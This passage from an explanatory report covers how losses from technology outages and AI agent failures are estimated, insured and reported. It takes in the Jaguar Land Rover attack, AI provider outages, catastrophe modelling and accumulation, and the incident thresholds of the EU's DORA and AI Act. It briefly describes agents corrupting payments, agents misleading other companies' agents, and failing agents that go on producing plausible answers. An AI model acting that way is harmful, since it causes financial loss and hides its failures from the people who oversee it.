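CyberCube estimates from its model that the outage affected more than 2,000 large organisations and possibly 70,000 in total, according to CIR Magazine's *AWS outage*. This estimate counts the organisations the failure reached, but some of them may have lost almost nothing. Volkswagen, for instance, connects 43 facilities and more than 1,200 AI applications through a platform that runs on AWS. Carmakers nevertheless avoided immediate, widespread shutdowns, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions, so a list of AWS customers would have been a poor guide to lost production that day.

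### Adding suppliers' losses after the Jaguar Land Rover attack

In late August 2025, hackers attacked the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), which halted production at its main UK plants for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), an independent UK body that estimates the cost of cyber incidents, put the loss to the UK at £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations. Unlike the CrowdStrike outage, this was an attack on a single company, and most of the other organisations lost money because they supplied JLR or sold its cars.

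The estimated loss depends first on how one values a car that JLR didn't build. David Bailey, an economist quoted by Car Dealer Magazine, estimated that JLR makes about 1,000 cars a day and sells them for about £72,000 each. A lost day therefore costs about £72 million in revenue, but only about £5 million in profit. (The article also mistakenly describes the £5 million as lost revenue.) Safe Security's *Jaguar Land Rover Attack Costs Could Surpass $1.5 Billion* measures the loss as revenue minus avoidable costs, which comes to about £20 million a day.

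The third measure is the right one for a stoppage. Lost revenue overstates the loss because a closed factory saves the money it would have spent on parts, while lost profit understates it because the factory still pays rent and most wages. The CMC used fixed costs plus lost profit, which is equivalent to the third measure. ITPro's *Former NCSC head says the Jaguar Land Rover attack* reports the CMC's figure as £108 million a week for nearly 5,000 vehicles, or about £22,000 per vehicle.

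This choice also determines whether an analyst can add suppliers' losses without counting anything twice. Suppose a car sells for £70,000 and contains parts worth £50,000. When production stops, the carmaker saves the £50,000, so its net loss is £20,000. The supplier loses £50,000 in sales but saves £35,000 on materials and energy, so its net loss is £15,000.

| | Lost sales | Costs saved | Loss |
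|---|---|---|---|
| Carmaker | £70,000 | £50,000 | £20,000 |
| Parts supplier | £50,000 | £35,000 | £15,000 |
| **Sum** | **£120,000** | | **£35,000** |

Adding the two companies' lost sales gives £120,000 for a car that would have sold for £70,000, because both companies' sales include the parts. This is the same mistake as adding up missed payments along a chain of banks. The £35,000 total counts each company's own contribution once. If the firms that sell the materials also lose business, the analyst can add their contributions in the same way.

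The CMC uses six cost measures and counts supply chain interruption as a separate one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. Separate categories help prevent double counting, but they are enough only if the suppliers' losses also exclude the costs those suppliers saved. Neither Infosecurity Magazine nor ITPro explains how the CMC valued those losses.

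A total that covers only companies can also miss workers' losses. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions reports that one supplier dismissed 40 people, almost half its staff. The supplier's loss fell because it no longer had to pay their wages, but the workers lost that income. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to JLR, and the CMC assumed that the guarantee would cost taxpayers nothing. Counting both the loan and the losses it helped to finance would have counted the same money twice.

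JLR itself bore more than half of the £1.9 billion, or over £950 million. Five weeks at £108 million a week account for only £540 million of that, so the rest must come from the slow restart, IT repairs and other recovery costs. According to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*, the CMC expected full recovery only in January 2026, based on how long JLR took to restart after the first Covid lockdown.

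Catching up after the stoppage could have reduced the loss. Industry discussions suggested that JLR could run at 120% of its earlier capacity for three months, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *‘UK’s Most Damaging Cyber Event’*. An extra 20% over 13 weeks replaces 2.6 weeks of production, about half of what is lost in a five-week stoppage. Cars that JLR had already built could also have kept sales going, but dealers could not register or deliver them. The attack coincided with September 1, when new UK number plates come out and many people buy cars. Some of those buyers probably waited and others bought another make, but the factories' records don't show how many did each.

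Insurance Business' *We don't know where 40,000 new cars are* lists the sales value of production, the expenses saved and the ability to make up output afterwards as factors often considered in business-interruption insurance. These correspond closely to the terms of the halted-work formula.

JLR's accounts provide a partial check on the CMC's estimate. JLR (2025) reported £196 million of cyber costs for the quarter to September, and JLR (2026) added £64 million for the following quarter. JLR lists this £260 million under exceptional items, separate from the profit it lost on cars it didn't sell. Before exceptional items, JLR lost £485 million in the September quarter, compared with a profit of £398 million a year earlier. That fall of £883 million is large enough to make the CMC's figure believable, but JLR also blames US tariffs and the end of older Jaguar models, and it doesn't divide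 the fall among the three causes. The accounts are also worldwide, while the CMC counted only UK losses.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated the cost of the Jaguar Land Rover hack from public financial, sales and supplier data, without confirmed operational data from the company, according to Plant Services' *Cyberattack monitoring group estimates Jaguar hack cost UK $2.5 billion* (2025). In *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*, Leiserson (2025) praises the centre's speed and openness but writes that it still has to validate its first estimates. He calls independent assessments of the cost of cyber incidents "near non-existent" because the victims and the firms that help them have the best data and little reason to share it.

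### What AI providers record

AI companies log their faults and repairs on public status pages. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) covers an outage on September 29, 2026. Errors began at 14:00 UTC, and existing conversations were mostly working again by 14:36. A second fault still prevented many users from signing in or starting new agent sessions, and most services recovered by 14:59. The outage therefore lasted 36 minutes for users in the middle of a conversation and 59 minutes for those who needed a new session. Anthropic also warned that some messages sent during that hour might not have been saved, so some users may have lost work they had already done.

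The log records times, products and types of error, but not how many tasks stopped or what they were worth. An error rate wouldn't be enough to work out either figure, because an agent can retry automatically, and Anthropic told users that retrying might succeed. If half of all requests fail at random and an agent tries five times, about 3% of its tasks fail. Failures cluster in a real outage, so the share would be higher, but it could still be far below the error rate.

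Losses also depend on which product fails. TechRadar's *Is Claude down?* reports that on March 11, 2026, Anthropic's chatbot and its coding agent, Claude Code, had problems for about two hours, but the API, which other companies' software uses to access the models, was unaffected. A company whose agents used only the API would have lost nothing. International Business Times' *ChatGPT Down?* describes a user for whom, one day in November 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT still answered messages but could not create or read simple files in the mode meant for completing tasks. OpenAI's status page listed no incident for that day.

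Outside monitors report different amounts of downtime. Outage.Report's *Is Claude down?*, which relies on user reports, counted 17 Claude incidents totaling 13 hours 59 minutes in the year to August 24, 2026. By this count, Claude was available 99.8% of the time. The site lists one disruption of about two hours for August 18 to 20. For the same three days, NoCrash's *Is Claude / Anthropic down?*, which copies entries from Anthropic's status page, lists at least four incidents totaling almost four hours. User reports probably miss the smaller faults. International Business Times cites a monitor that counted more than 100 ChatGPT incidents between mid-August and mid-November, from minor faults in one feature to wider disruptions, and an outage of about 10 hours on November 11.

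Contracts for online services often include service credits, which are discounts on the customer's bill when the service is available less than the provider promised. Suppose a company pays $2,000 a month and gets 10% back if availability falls below 99.9%. An outage of three hours in a 30-day month lowers availability to 99.6%, so the company gets a $200 credit. Its loss in the earlier example was $2,040. If each task had been worth a hundred times as much and the costs of delay and rerouting had risen in proportion, the loss would have been $204,000, but the credit would still have been $200. Service credits are therefore a poor measure of what an outage cost the customer, because they are calculated from the customer's bill.

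None of these status pages, news reports or monitoring sites gives a figure for customers' losses. They record when a service failed and sometimes how many people complained. That is enough to estimate how long an outage lasted, but not N, s, R, C or v. An estimate like Parametrix's for CrowdStrike would also require data on which companies' agents depended on the provider and how much of their work they recovered.

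Rerouting work to another AI service may be less reliable than expected, because the backup may fail at the same time. On September 3, 2026, users reported problems with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok within a little over an hour, according to Gândul's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini și Grok au avut probleme*. OpenAI and Anthropic both confirmed serious errors. The evidence for Gemini was much weaker, since US user reports peaked at only about 435, against almost 38,000 for ChatGPT. The services may have shared a fault, users leaving one may have overloaded another, or the timing may have been a coincidence. A company that had planned to switch from ChatGPT to Claude that morning could have found both failing. Its recovery rate would have dropped just when it had the most work to reroute, which is similar to the wrong-way risk that Nagaraj and Lee describe.

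A company can measure most of this itself. Its logs should record which tasks were waiting when a provider failed, when each one finished and which service did the work. It could also block its agents' access to the provider for an hour and count how many tasks the backup and the staff complete. With the backup available, this test would overstate recovery in an outage like the one on September 3, so the company would need to repeat it with the backup blocked too.

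## Insurers' conversion of agent failures into money

An insurer that covers agent failures has to estimate their total cost across all its customers before they happen. Insurers make such estimates for hurricanes and earthquakes with catastrophe models. CyberCube, which estimated the insured cost of the AWS outage, builds similar models for cyber risk.

### From a faulty update to an insurance payment

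A catastrophe model starts with a set of possible events and the annual probability of each. It combines them with a record of which customers depend on which providers and how much each customer has at stake. For each event, the model estimates how much of their stake each customer would lose, then applies the terms of that customer's policy. These terms include the deductible, which is the part of a loss the customer bears before the insurer pays, the limit, which is the most the insurer will pay, and exclusions, which are causes of loss the policy doesn't cover.

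The numbers in this example are invented. A provider releases a faulty update to an AI model, M. For one day, agents that run on M misplace the decimal point in some of the invoices they pay, and the overpayments make up 10% of the money they send out. The companies using these agents recover 60% of the overpayments, so each loses 4% of its payments for the day.

The insurer has five customers, each with a $1 million deductible and a $10 million limit. E's policy excludes faults in another company's model. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

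| Customer | Model | Payments that day | Loss | Insurer pays | Customer bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | M | 20 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | M | 100 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| C | M | 500 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| D | Another | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | M | 250 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | | | **34.8** | **13** | **21.8** |

For every policy except E's, the rule is

Payment = min( limit , max( 0 , loss − deductible ) )

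C loses 20. The deductible leaves 19, but the policy limit caps the insurer's payment at 10. The policies only divide the loss of 34.8 between the insurer and its customers.

If the fault lasts three days, C's loss triples to 60, but the insurer still pays 10, so C bears 50. Across all five customers, the loss rises to 104.4 and the insurer's payments rise only to 21.4, so its share of the loss falls from 37% to 20%. The policy limit caps the insurer's exposure by contract, as a loan does for a bank, but the customer's own loss has no cap.

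Suppose the one-day fault has a 2% chance of happening in any year, the three-day fault has a 0.5% chance, and the two never happen in the same year. The insurer's average annual payment is then 0.02 × 13 + 0.005 × 21.4, or about $0.37 million. Its 1-in-100-year loss, the largest amount that payments have at least a 1% chance of reaching, is $13 million. Its 1-in-250-year loss is $21.4 million. The insurer needs premiums that cover the average payment and enough capital to cover the bad years. A full model repeats the calculation for thousands of events.

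The insurer's payment also depends on what counts as one event. C's loss of $20 million might consist of 2,000 overpayments of $10,000 each. If they are one event, the insurer pays $10 million. If each is a separate event, each falls below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. If the policy treats them as two events of $10 million, and the limit applies to each, the insurer pays $18 million.

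In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on how to insure AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) recall that billions of dollars depended on whether courts treated the attacks on the Twin Towers as one event or two. They suggest that AI policies state, for example, whether similar errors caused by one bad dataset count as a single loss.

### Many policies on one model

A limit caps what the insurer pays on each policy, but the insurer may have to pay on every policy at once. If 1,000 customers run their agents on M and each has a $10 million limit, one bad update to M could cost the insurer up to $10 billion. Insurers use the term "accumulation" for this build-up of exposure to a single cause.

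*AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, describes how CyberCube breaks a large cyber event into an attacker, a method of attack, a technology that many companies depend on, and the resulting harm. CyberCube calls the shared technology a single point of failure, and an AI provider can be one. CyberCube has a separate family of events for failures in the AI supply chain, including the loss of a model through an outage or withdrawal and the corruption of a model that continues to run.

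A model can become unavailable without breaking down. According to Laux and colleagues, Anthropic's Fable 5 was withdrawn in June 2026 after three days on sale and returned on July 1 after negotiations with the US government. A corrupted model may do more damage than an unavailable one, because the agents keep working. In the invented example, the faulty update caused invoices to be paid wrongly, whereas an outage of M would have delayed them.

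CyberCube's main difficulty is recording exposure. A scan from outside can show that a company uses Anthropic's Claude, but can't easily show what the company uses it for. An insurer with only such scans could fill in the "Model" column of the table but not the payments column, and the loss depends on both. Questionnaires help, but the answers go out of date quickly as companies change how they use AI. Laux and colleagues therefore expect insurers to need regular data from inside the company, with its consent. Their framework gives no probabilities or loss amounts.

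According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have more than 80% of the market for giving business software access to models. The three companies run separate models, so a single fault wouldn't necessarily reach 80% of agents. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks what share of agents relies on the same providers, tools or data sources, so market share is only a rough substitute for that figure.

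Insurers consider backups a partial protection because most developers of AI applications can switch to another provider. Switching should help in an outage, provided the backup doesn't fail at the same time. It helps much less with a corrupted model, because developers have no reason to switch if the agent appears to be working.

For now, insurers control accumulation with exclusions and low limits. Trout and colleagues put the limits of standalone AI policies at up to $50 million, one or two orders of magnitude below what the largest companies will want. They recommend excluding failures of outside models until insurers can price them. An exclusion protects the insurer by leaving the loss with the customer, as it did with E. It is also hard to enforce without detailed logs showing whether the model or the customer's configuration caused the loss. E would have a financial reason to argue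 that the mistake was its own, because the exclusion would then not apply.

### The eight components

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a system with eight components. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which offers insurance, audits and certification for agents (Fortune, 2025). The other authors include insurers, brokers, academics and employees of AI companies, but they and their employers do not necessarily endorse every claim.

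| Component | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Incident data | Pool records of failures and near misses |
| Accumulation research and catastrophe models | Estimate and reduce losses that hit many customers together |
| Standards | Set minimum requirements that auditors can check |
| Contract design | Define what a policy covers, what it excludes and what counts as one loss |
| Risk selection | Test an applicant's agents and safeguards before offering cover |
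| Pricing | Turn test results, usage and claims into a premium |
| Monitoring | Repeat the tests and track usage while the policy runs |
| Incident response and claims | Contain the failure, find its cause and pay valid claims |

Incident data come first because most of the other components need them. Trout and colleagues want each record to include the type of system, the harm, the root cause and the estimated loss. The loss is the hardest to obtain because public incident databases rarely if ever give exact costs, and companies settle many lawsuits privately. A failing agent may also go on producing plausible answers, so some failures never enter any record.

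Insurers estimate the cost of an agent failure from the costs of similar accidents that didn't involve AI. A leaked customer file should cost about the same whether an employee or an agent leaked it. This is reasonable for the cost of a single leak, but it gives little information about how often agents leak files or how many an agent would leak before anyone noticed.

The best precedent Trout and colleagues give for pooling data is the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists and their insurers analysed malpractice claims to find safer practices. Deaths under anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and they count the project among the main causes. Insurers usually prefer to keep claims data to themselves, but Trout and colleagues argue that AI data lose their value within months, so insurers gain little by keeping them private.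 That loss of value also makes pooled data less useful.

They propose to fill the gap with tests. Performance evaluations estimate how often the current version of a system fails in ordinary use. Red teaming, a deliberate attempt to make the system fail, shows how severe a failure can be. An insurer can repeat both after every update.

Trout and colleagues ask for catastrophe-modelling scenarios that define the event, describe how losses spread and estimate the 1-in-100-year or 1-in-250-year loss. They list six sources of accumulation: changes in the law, cloud providers, widely used applications and tools, model providers, weaknesses common to all models, and unexpected interactions among agents.

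Interactions between agents are the hardest to fit into a catastrophe model. An insurer cannot tell from a record of shared providers how one company's agent might mislead another's. It would need transmission coefficients between companies, and the laboratory experiments measured them only within small groups of agents. Trout and colleagues expect that at most fifty people worldwide study failures among multiple agents full time.

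### Measuring what an agent puts at risk

The report's pricing formula is, in outline,

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × adjustments) / (1 − profit margin)

The adjustments reflect the system's design, the customer's industry and accumulation. Suppose an agent handles a million tasks a year, one in 10,000 goes wrong, and each failure costs the insurer $2,000. The expected cost is $200,000. Multiplying by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for a risky industry and 1.25 for accumulation raises it to $300,000, and a 10% profit margin brings the premium to about $333,000. Severity, here $2,000, has to be the insurer's cost after the deductible and limit, which can be far below the customer's loss.

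Insurers often use a company's size or revenue to measure exposure. Trout and colleagues prefer a direct measure of AI use, such as the number of requests to a model or the amount of text it processes. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, puts more weight on the agent's authority, meaning which systems it can change and which actions need a person's approval. Zhu's scale runs from assistants that only produce text or code, through agents that carry out transactions, to agents that control physical equipment.

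Usage and authority can rank agents in opposite orders. An agent that summarises long reports processes far more text than one that approves a single transfer a day, but it can't move money, while the transfer agent could lose millions. Usage measures the opportunities for failure, and authority largely determines how much each failure can cost, as blast radius does in Nagaraj and Lee's formula. An insurer needs both measures, and it still has to convert Zhu's levels into dollar amounts.

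### Policies that don't mention AI

An older policy may neither include nor exclude AI. Insurers call this silent cover, and whether it pays depends on how the policy's general wording applies to a particular failure.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. For each pair, three people judged whether the public evidence showed explicit cover, silent cover, an exclusion or no position. They accepted marketing material as evidence of explicit cover, so their count of explicit cover is an upper limit, and they warn that it doesn't predict which claims insurers would pay.

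Leung and colleagues found that insurers are dividing AI risk by type. Some products focus on declining model performance, others on false output, copyright or deepfakes. Older policies still cover some of the remaining risks without mentioning them, which is known as silent cover. Leung and colleagues identify the failure of a widely used model as the one truly new problem, because insurance works best when customers' losses are independent.

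Several types of insurance policy could each leave the overpayments in the invented example uncovered. Cyber insurance usually responds to a security event such as unauthorized access, but the agents used access that their companies had given them. In Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, the head of Armilla AI, which sells AI cover, calls cases without a conventional attacker the harder ones. Errors-and-omissions insurance typically pays when a client claims that a company's work was faulty, but here the company itself lost the money. That insurance better fits a hypothetical case in Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, in which an agent sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person.

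Reuters found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their policy wording, although some executives said exclusions for failures of a shared model were under discussion. Trout and colleagues report that regulators had approved more than 80% of the exclusion forms insurers had filed for general liability insurance.

### The 90% and $100 billion figures

In July 2026, the press reported that over 90% of insurers' AI exposure was in silent cover and that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), which relays a Financial Times story, attributes both figures to AIUC. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* identifies the study as *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which contains both figures.

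The report takes the 90% figure from another source and shows no calculation. It dates the figure to March 2026 and applies it to AI agents, a narrower category than the "artificial intelligence" in PYMNTS's summary. The same sentence quotes the view that insurers' portfolio managers don't know how exposed they are because they have no data. If so, it is hard to see how anyone could have measured the share precisely.

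The percentage also depends on the definition of exposure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that insurers have 1,000 ordinary policies with limits of $10 million each and 20 AI policies with limits of $50 million each. Silent cover in the ordinary policies then accounts for 91% of the combined limits. But if the expected AI loss is $1,000 on each ordinary policy and $100,000 on each AI policy, it accounts for only a third of expected losses. Most exposure is probably in older policies, since AI policies are new and scarce, but "over 90%" is better treated as an informed guess.

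The $100 billion is a hypothetical starting point. Trout and colleagues write that a disaster causing about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years. For comparison, they point to two works that they cite elsewhere as examples of cyber catastrophe modelling. The passage doesn't specify an event, the customers affected or an annual probability, so the $100 billion figure did not come from a catastrophe model for AI. Rosanes correctly calls it a scenario, while PYMNTS says the report "estimates" it.

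The trillions would mostly come afterwards, as insurers withdraw cover, companies stop adopting AI and investors pull out. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers restricted terrorism cover until governments stepped in. Such a reaction would increase the total loss, much as default costs do in bank models. But lost economic output and direct damage are different measures, so an analyst shouldn't simply add them. Trout and colleagues expect private markets to offer almost no cover for disasters above $50 billion, so insurers wouldn't pay most of the $100 billion.

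Trout and colleagues do explain how they calculated another figure, the roughly $200 billion of US output that they say depends on insurers. They start with an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that AI will raise output by 5.4% within ten years, about $1.97 trillion, and scale it by an index of how prepared the US is for AI. Lowering the index from 0.77 to 0.71 removes $154 billion, and raising it to 0.79 adds $51 billion. The $200 billion is the gap between these two cases. They chose both changes to the index themselves, and only the $154 billion is a loss compared with the IMF's forecast.

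Some people in the industry call the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new AI insurance. AIUC would benefit from more demand for it, which is a good reason to give little weight to the two headline figures. But the problem of unclear wording doesn't depend on those figures. Leung and colleagues also describe it, and the insurers in Reuters' article were already revising their policies.

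### Money as the common unit

An insurer has to predict what it will pay for a failure, and other people largely determine that amount, so it doesn't have to decide for itself what a leaked record is worth. Contracts set penalties for late work, repair firms send bills and courts award damages. A Canadian tribunal, for example, ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled. Insurers can use the exchange rates between different harms that courts and markets produce, although Nagaraj and Lee see no defensible one. Expressing everything in money also lets insurers apply deductibles and limits, add up losses across thousands of policies and compare the total with their capital.

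These prices leave out any harm for which nobody can claim, and a model of insured losses counts such harm as zero. People who never learn that an agent leaked their medical records don't sue, so the leak may cost the insurer nothing. Similarly, Trout and colleagues treat diffuse harm to society as uninsurable because nobody can bring a case over it.

Claims also understate losses that do have a price. In the invented example, the insurer pays $13 million of the $34.8 million its customers lose. The gap is large in cyber insurance, where Trout and colleagues report that insured companies recover only 28% of their losses in the average breach. For the whole economy, they put the insured share at 1% to 10%. They also give worldwide cyber premiums of $16 billion and total cyber losses in the tens of trillions. Estimates of uninsured loss are evidently very rough, because if all these figures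 are annual, they can't all be right. Paying even 1% of $10 trillion would take $100 billion, far more than the premiums.

Insurers also have few past claims from which to estimate future ones. Li adds that agents leave sparse records and can behave differently when given the same task, so even the existing claims may be hard to learn much from. Zhu points out that cyber insurers began with scenarios and estimates of exposure before they had long claims histories.

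Insurers have sometimes estimated rare events well without much data. Early nuclear insurers estimated that serious accidents would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, which according to Trout and colleagues was the right order of magnitude, while a government estimate of one in 20,000 was too low. This precedent may not carry over to AI models, which change much faster than nuclear plants.

The same harm can also lead to very different payouts. Trout and colleagues expect that lawsuits over deaths linked to AI could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars, partly because the defendants are rich and the victims were young. A small company might pay much less for the same death. US juries can also add punitive damages that many European courts would not award, so a model that uses American settlements for European customers could overstate what insurers will pay there.

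A change in the law can also raise or lower the damages owed for many harms at once. If 500 customers each face a $1 million claim and an appeal court doubles the damages for that kind of harm, the total rises from $500 million to $1 billion, even though no agent has made another mistake.

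## European incident rules that use several thresholds

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect for banks, insurers and other financial firms in January 2025, sets rules for which failures these firms must report. The rules do not convert lost data, delays and bad publicity into euros. An insurer has to price an agent failure because it may have to pay for it, but a regulator only has to decide whether the failure must be reported.

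DORA covers information and communication technology (ICT) in general, so a bank applies the same incident test to its AI agents as to its card terminals. Cyprus Mail's *EU authorities warn of rising cross-border ICT risks in finance* (2026) defines an ICT-related incident as an unplanned event, or a series of linked events, that compromises the security of a firm's systems and affects its data or services. Corrupted data fits this definition, but an agent's bad decision based on correct data may not, although the loss could be just as large.

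### When an incident is major

Firms must report major incidents. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772*, which remains in force, sets a threshold for each of six criteria used to identify them.

| Criterion | What meets the threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | The incident affects more than 10% of the service's clients, more than 100,000 clients, more than 30% of the financial counterparts involved, more than 10% of the average daily number or value of transactions, or any especially important client or counterpart |
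| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints from different clients, a likely failure to meet regulatory requirements, or a likely loss of clients that matters to the business |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime in ICT services that support critical or important functions |
| Geographical spread | An impact in at least two EU member states |
| Data loss | Damage to data that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements, or a malicious intrusion that may lead to data loss |
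| Cost | More than €100,000, actual or likely |

A seventh criterion, critical services, has no numerical threshold but must always be met. An incident is major if it affects critical services and meets at least two of the six thresholds. Critical services include any financial service that requires authorisation.

A malicious intrusion that may lead to data loss counts as major without meeting a second threshold. Read literally, this exception leaves out intrusions that have already damaged data, which fall under the other half of the data-loss threshold. The European Commission evidently didn't intend this, since it wrote in its introduction to the rules that malicious access to critical systems should always count as major.

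Firms have to apply the test quickly because they must notify their supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major and within 24 hours of detecting it, according to Mondaq's *AFM Publishes Letter Reminding Firms Of DORA Reporting Requirements*. They may estimate figures they don't yet have. Even so, many respondents to the public consultation found the approach too complex, according to a Council of the European Union document.

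### One incident, classified twice

Suppose a bank's AI agents pay invoices for 20,000 business clients, all in one country. On an average day they make 10,000 payments worth €40 million. At 9:00 one morning, a faulty update from an outside data supplier corrupts some of the account numbers, and the agents send 150 payments to the wrong accounts. By 15:00, staff have corrected the account numbers and refunded the clients. The refunds come to €70,000, and overtime and legal advice cost another €20,000.

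| Criterion | What happened | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|
| Critical services | Payment services require authorisation | Yes (always required) |
| Clients and transactions | 120 clients (0.6%), 150 payments (1.5%), €70,000 (0.2% of daily value), no especially important client | No |
| Reputation | No press coverage or complaints | No |
| Duration | 6 hours, no downtime | No |
| Geographical spread | One country | No |
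| Data loss | Corrupted account numbers misdirected clients' money | Yes |
| Cost | €90,000 | No |

The incident meets only one of the six thresholds, so it is not major. If the refunds had been €85,000 instead of €70,000, the cost would have been €105,000, and the bank would have had to report the incident.

The bank might later recover €60,000 from the people who received the money by mistake, which would reduce its loss to €45,000. The incident would still be major, because DORA counts costs before subtracting any recoveries.

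The bank's own response can also change the result. Suppose the original error costs €90,000, and staff pause the agents for half an hour at 13:00 and finish the delayed payments at 15:00. When downtime delays a service, DORA measures the downtime from the start of the incident until the firm has fully provided the delayed service. Here that is six hours, so the incident meets the duration threshold and becomes major. The more careful response, pausing the agents, therefore triggers a report. The halted-work formula would instead count the delayed payments, which might be few.

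The criteria also overlap. If the corrupted file had left the bank unable to meet a regulatory requirement, that alone would have met the thresholds for both data loss and reputation and made the incident major.

### The weights inside the thresholds

Like Nagaraj and Lee's set of acceptable safeguards, the test doesn't require converting one kind of harm into another. It also works well in the first hours of an incident, because a bank that knows only that its costs will be between €200,000 and €5 million can already tell that it has passed the cost threshold.

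The value judgements are in the thresholds. A single news report counts as much as a cost of €100,001, which counts the same as a cost of €50 million. If the Commission halved the cost threshold, it would make money matter more in the classification without setting an explicit weight for it.

The thresholds also affect large and small firms differently. The €100,000 threshold is the same for every firm, so a large bank will reach it more easily than a small one. The threshold of 10% of clients rises with the number of clients a firm has, and the Commission added the threshold of 100,000 clients mainly for large firms. A bank with five million clients reaches the latter when an incident affects just over 2% of them.

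Because the test produces no total, it cannot show which of two major incidents was worse. Counting the thresholds met is not a reliable way to compare them, since one long outage can easily meet several by causing complaints, press coverage and extra costs. A major incident also doesn't necessarily harm customers much. Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, and two-thirds of them caused little or no disruption to clients, transactions and counterparts, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Some firms probably contained the damage in time, but the thresholds are also easy to reach. *Cyberangriffe, Drittanbieter, KI-Phishing* reports that, according to Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, even short failures of online banking or card payments quickly exceed them.

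DORA combines repeated failures when it applies its thresholds. If the supplier's fault recurs within six months and costs the bank another €90,000, the two incidents together cost €180,000 and count as one major incident. But DORA combines incidents only within one firm, so losses from a shared dependency can easily go unreported. If the same update costs 50 banks €90,000 each and none of them meets a second threshold, the total loss is €4.5 million and no bank has to report anything.

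### The AI Act's serious incidents

The EU's AI Act has a category of its own, the serious incident. Article 3(49) defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four kinds of harm, which *Serious Incident (AI Definition)* summarises:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
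- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One kind of harm is enough to meet the definition, which contains no numbers. This avoids an abrupt cut-off at €100,000, but two companies could reasonably disagree about whether the same damage is "serious".

The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report serious incidents. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, it normally has up to 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. These deadlines probably reflect how quickly authorities have to act to prevent further damage. They would make poor weights for comparing harms, since they would rank a power cut above a death.

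The duty also covers only high-risk systems. These include AI used for credit scoring, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, but probably not agents that pay invoices. If the faulty update had corrupted applicants' income data in a credit-scoring system, wrongly refused loans would have been a serious incident only if they caused one of the four harms, for example by breaching the applicants' right not to face discrimination.

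The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report only breaches of fundamental rights if they already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. If DORA counts as equivalent, a bank that builds its own credit-scoring agents would report most of the agents' failures only under DORA.

Sources give different dates for when the AI Act's reporting duty begins. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists it as in force since August 2, 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as credit scoring and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

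The disagreement comes from the 2026 amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do, but not Article 73. The article has formally applied since August 2026, but the later dates make more sense in practice because a provider can hardly have a duty to report on high-risk systems before the rules that define them apply. The Commission's guidance on the reporting duty was due by August 2, 2025, but Latvijas Banka still lists it as a draft.

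Separate reporting rules cover general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI disclosed the July attack on Hugging Face to the EU's AI Office. They argue that the AI Act made this attack reportable but may not require reporting of future incidents.

### What the reports could tell a contagion model

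The European Commission wanted DORA's incident reports to support supervision and help prevent contagion between financial firms. A contagion model would need data on where each failure started, which dependency it spread through, and what share of the loss passed along at each step.

DORA's incident reports are most useful for finding where an incident began. Firms must consider the root cause when deciding whether incidents are recurring, and supervisors use it to decide which other countries to inform. The EU authorities could therefore calculate that about 29% of major incidents in 2025 began with failures at third-party providers, according to Mondaq.

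The German figures also give some information about dependencies. BaFin received 733 reports in 2025, and 315 of them came from only about 60 shared incidents, or about five reports each. If each of the other 418 reports described a separate incident, there were roughly 480 incidents. About 1,200 firms were affected by at least one, more than the number of reports, probably because a provider can file a single report for all its customers. Treating the 733 reports as independent failures would greatly underestimate how often firms fail together.

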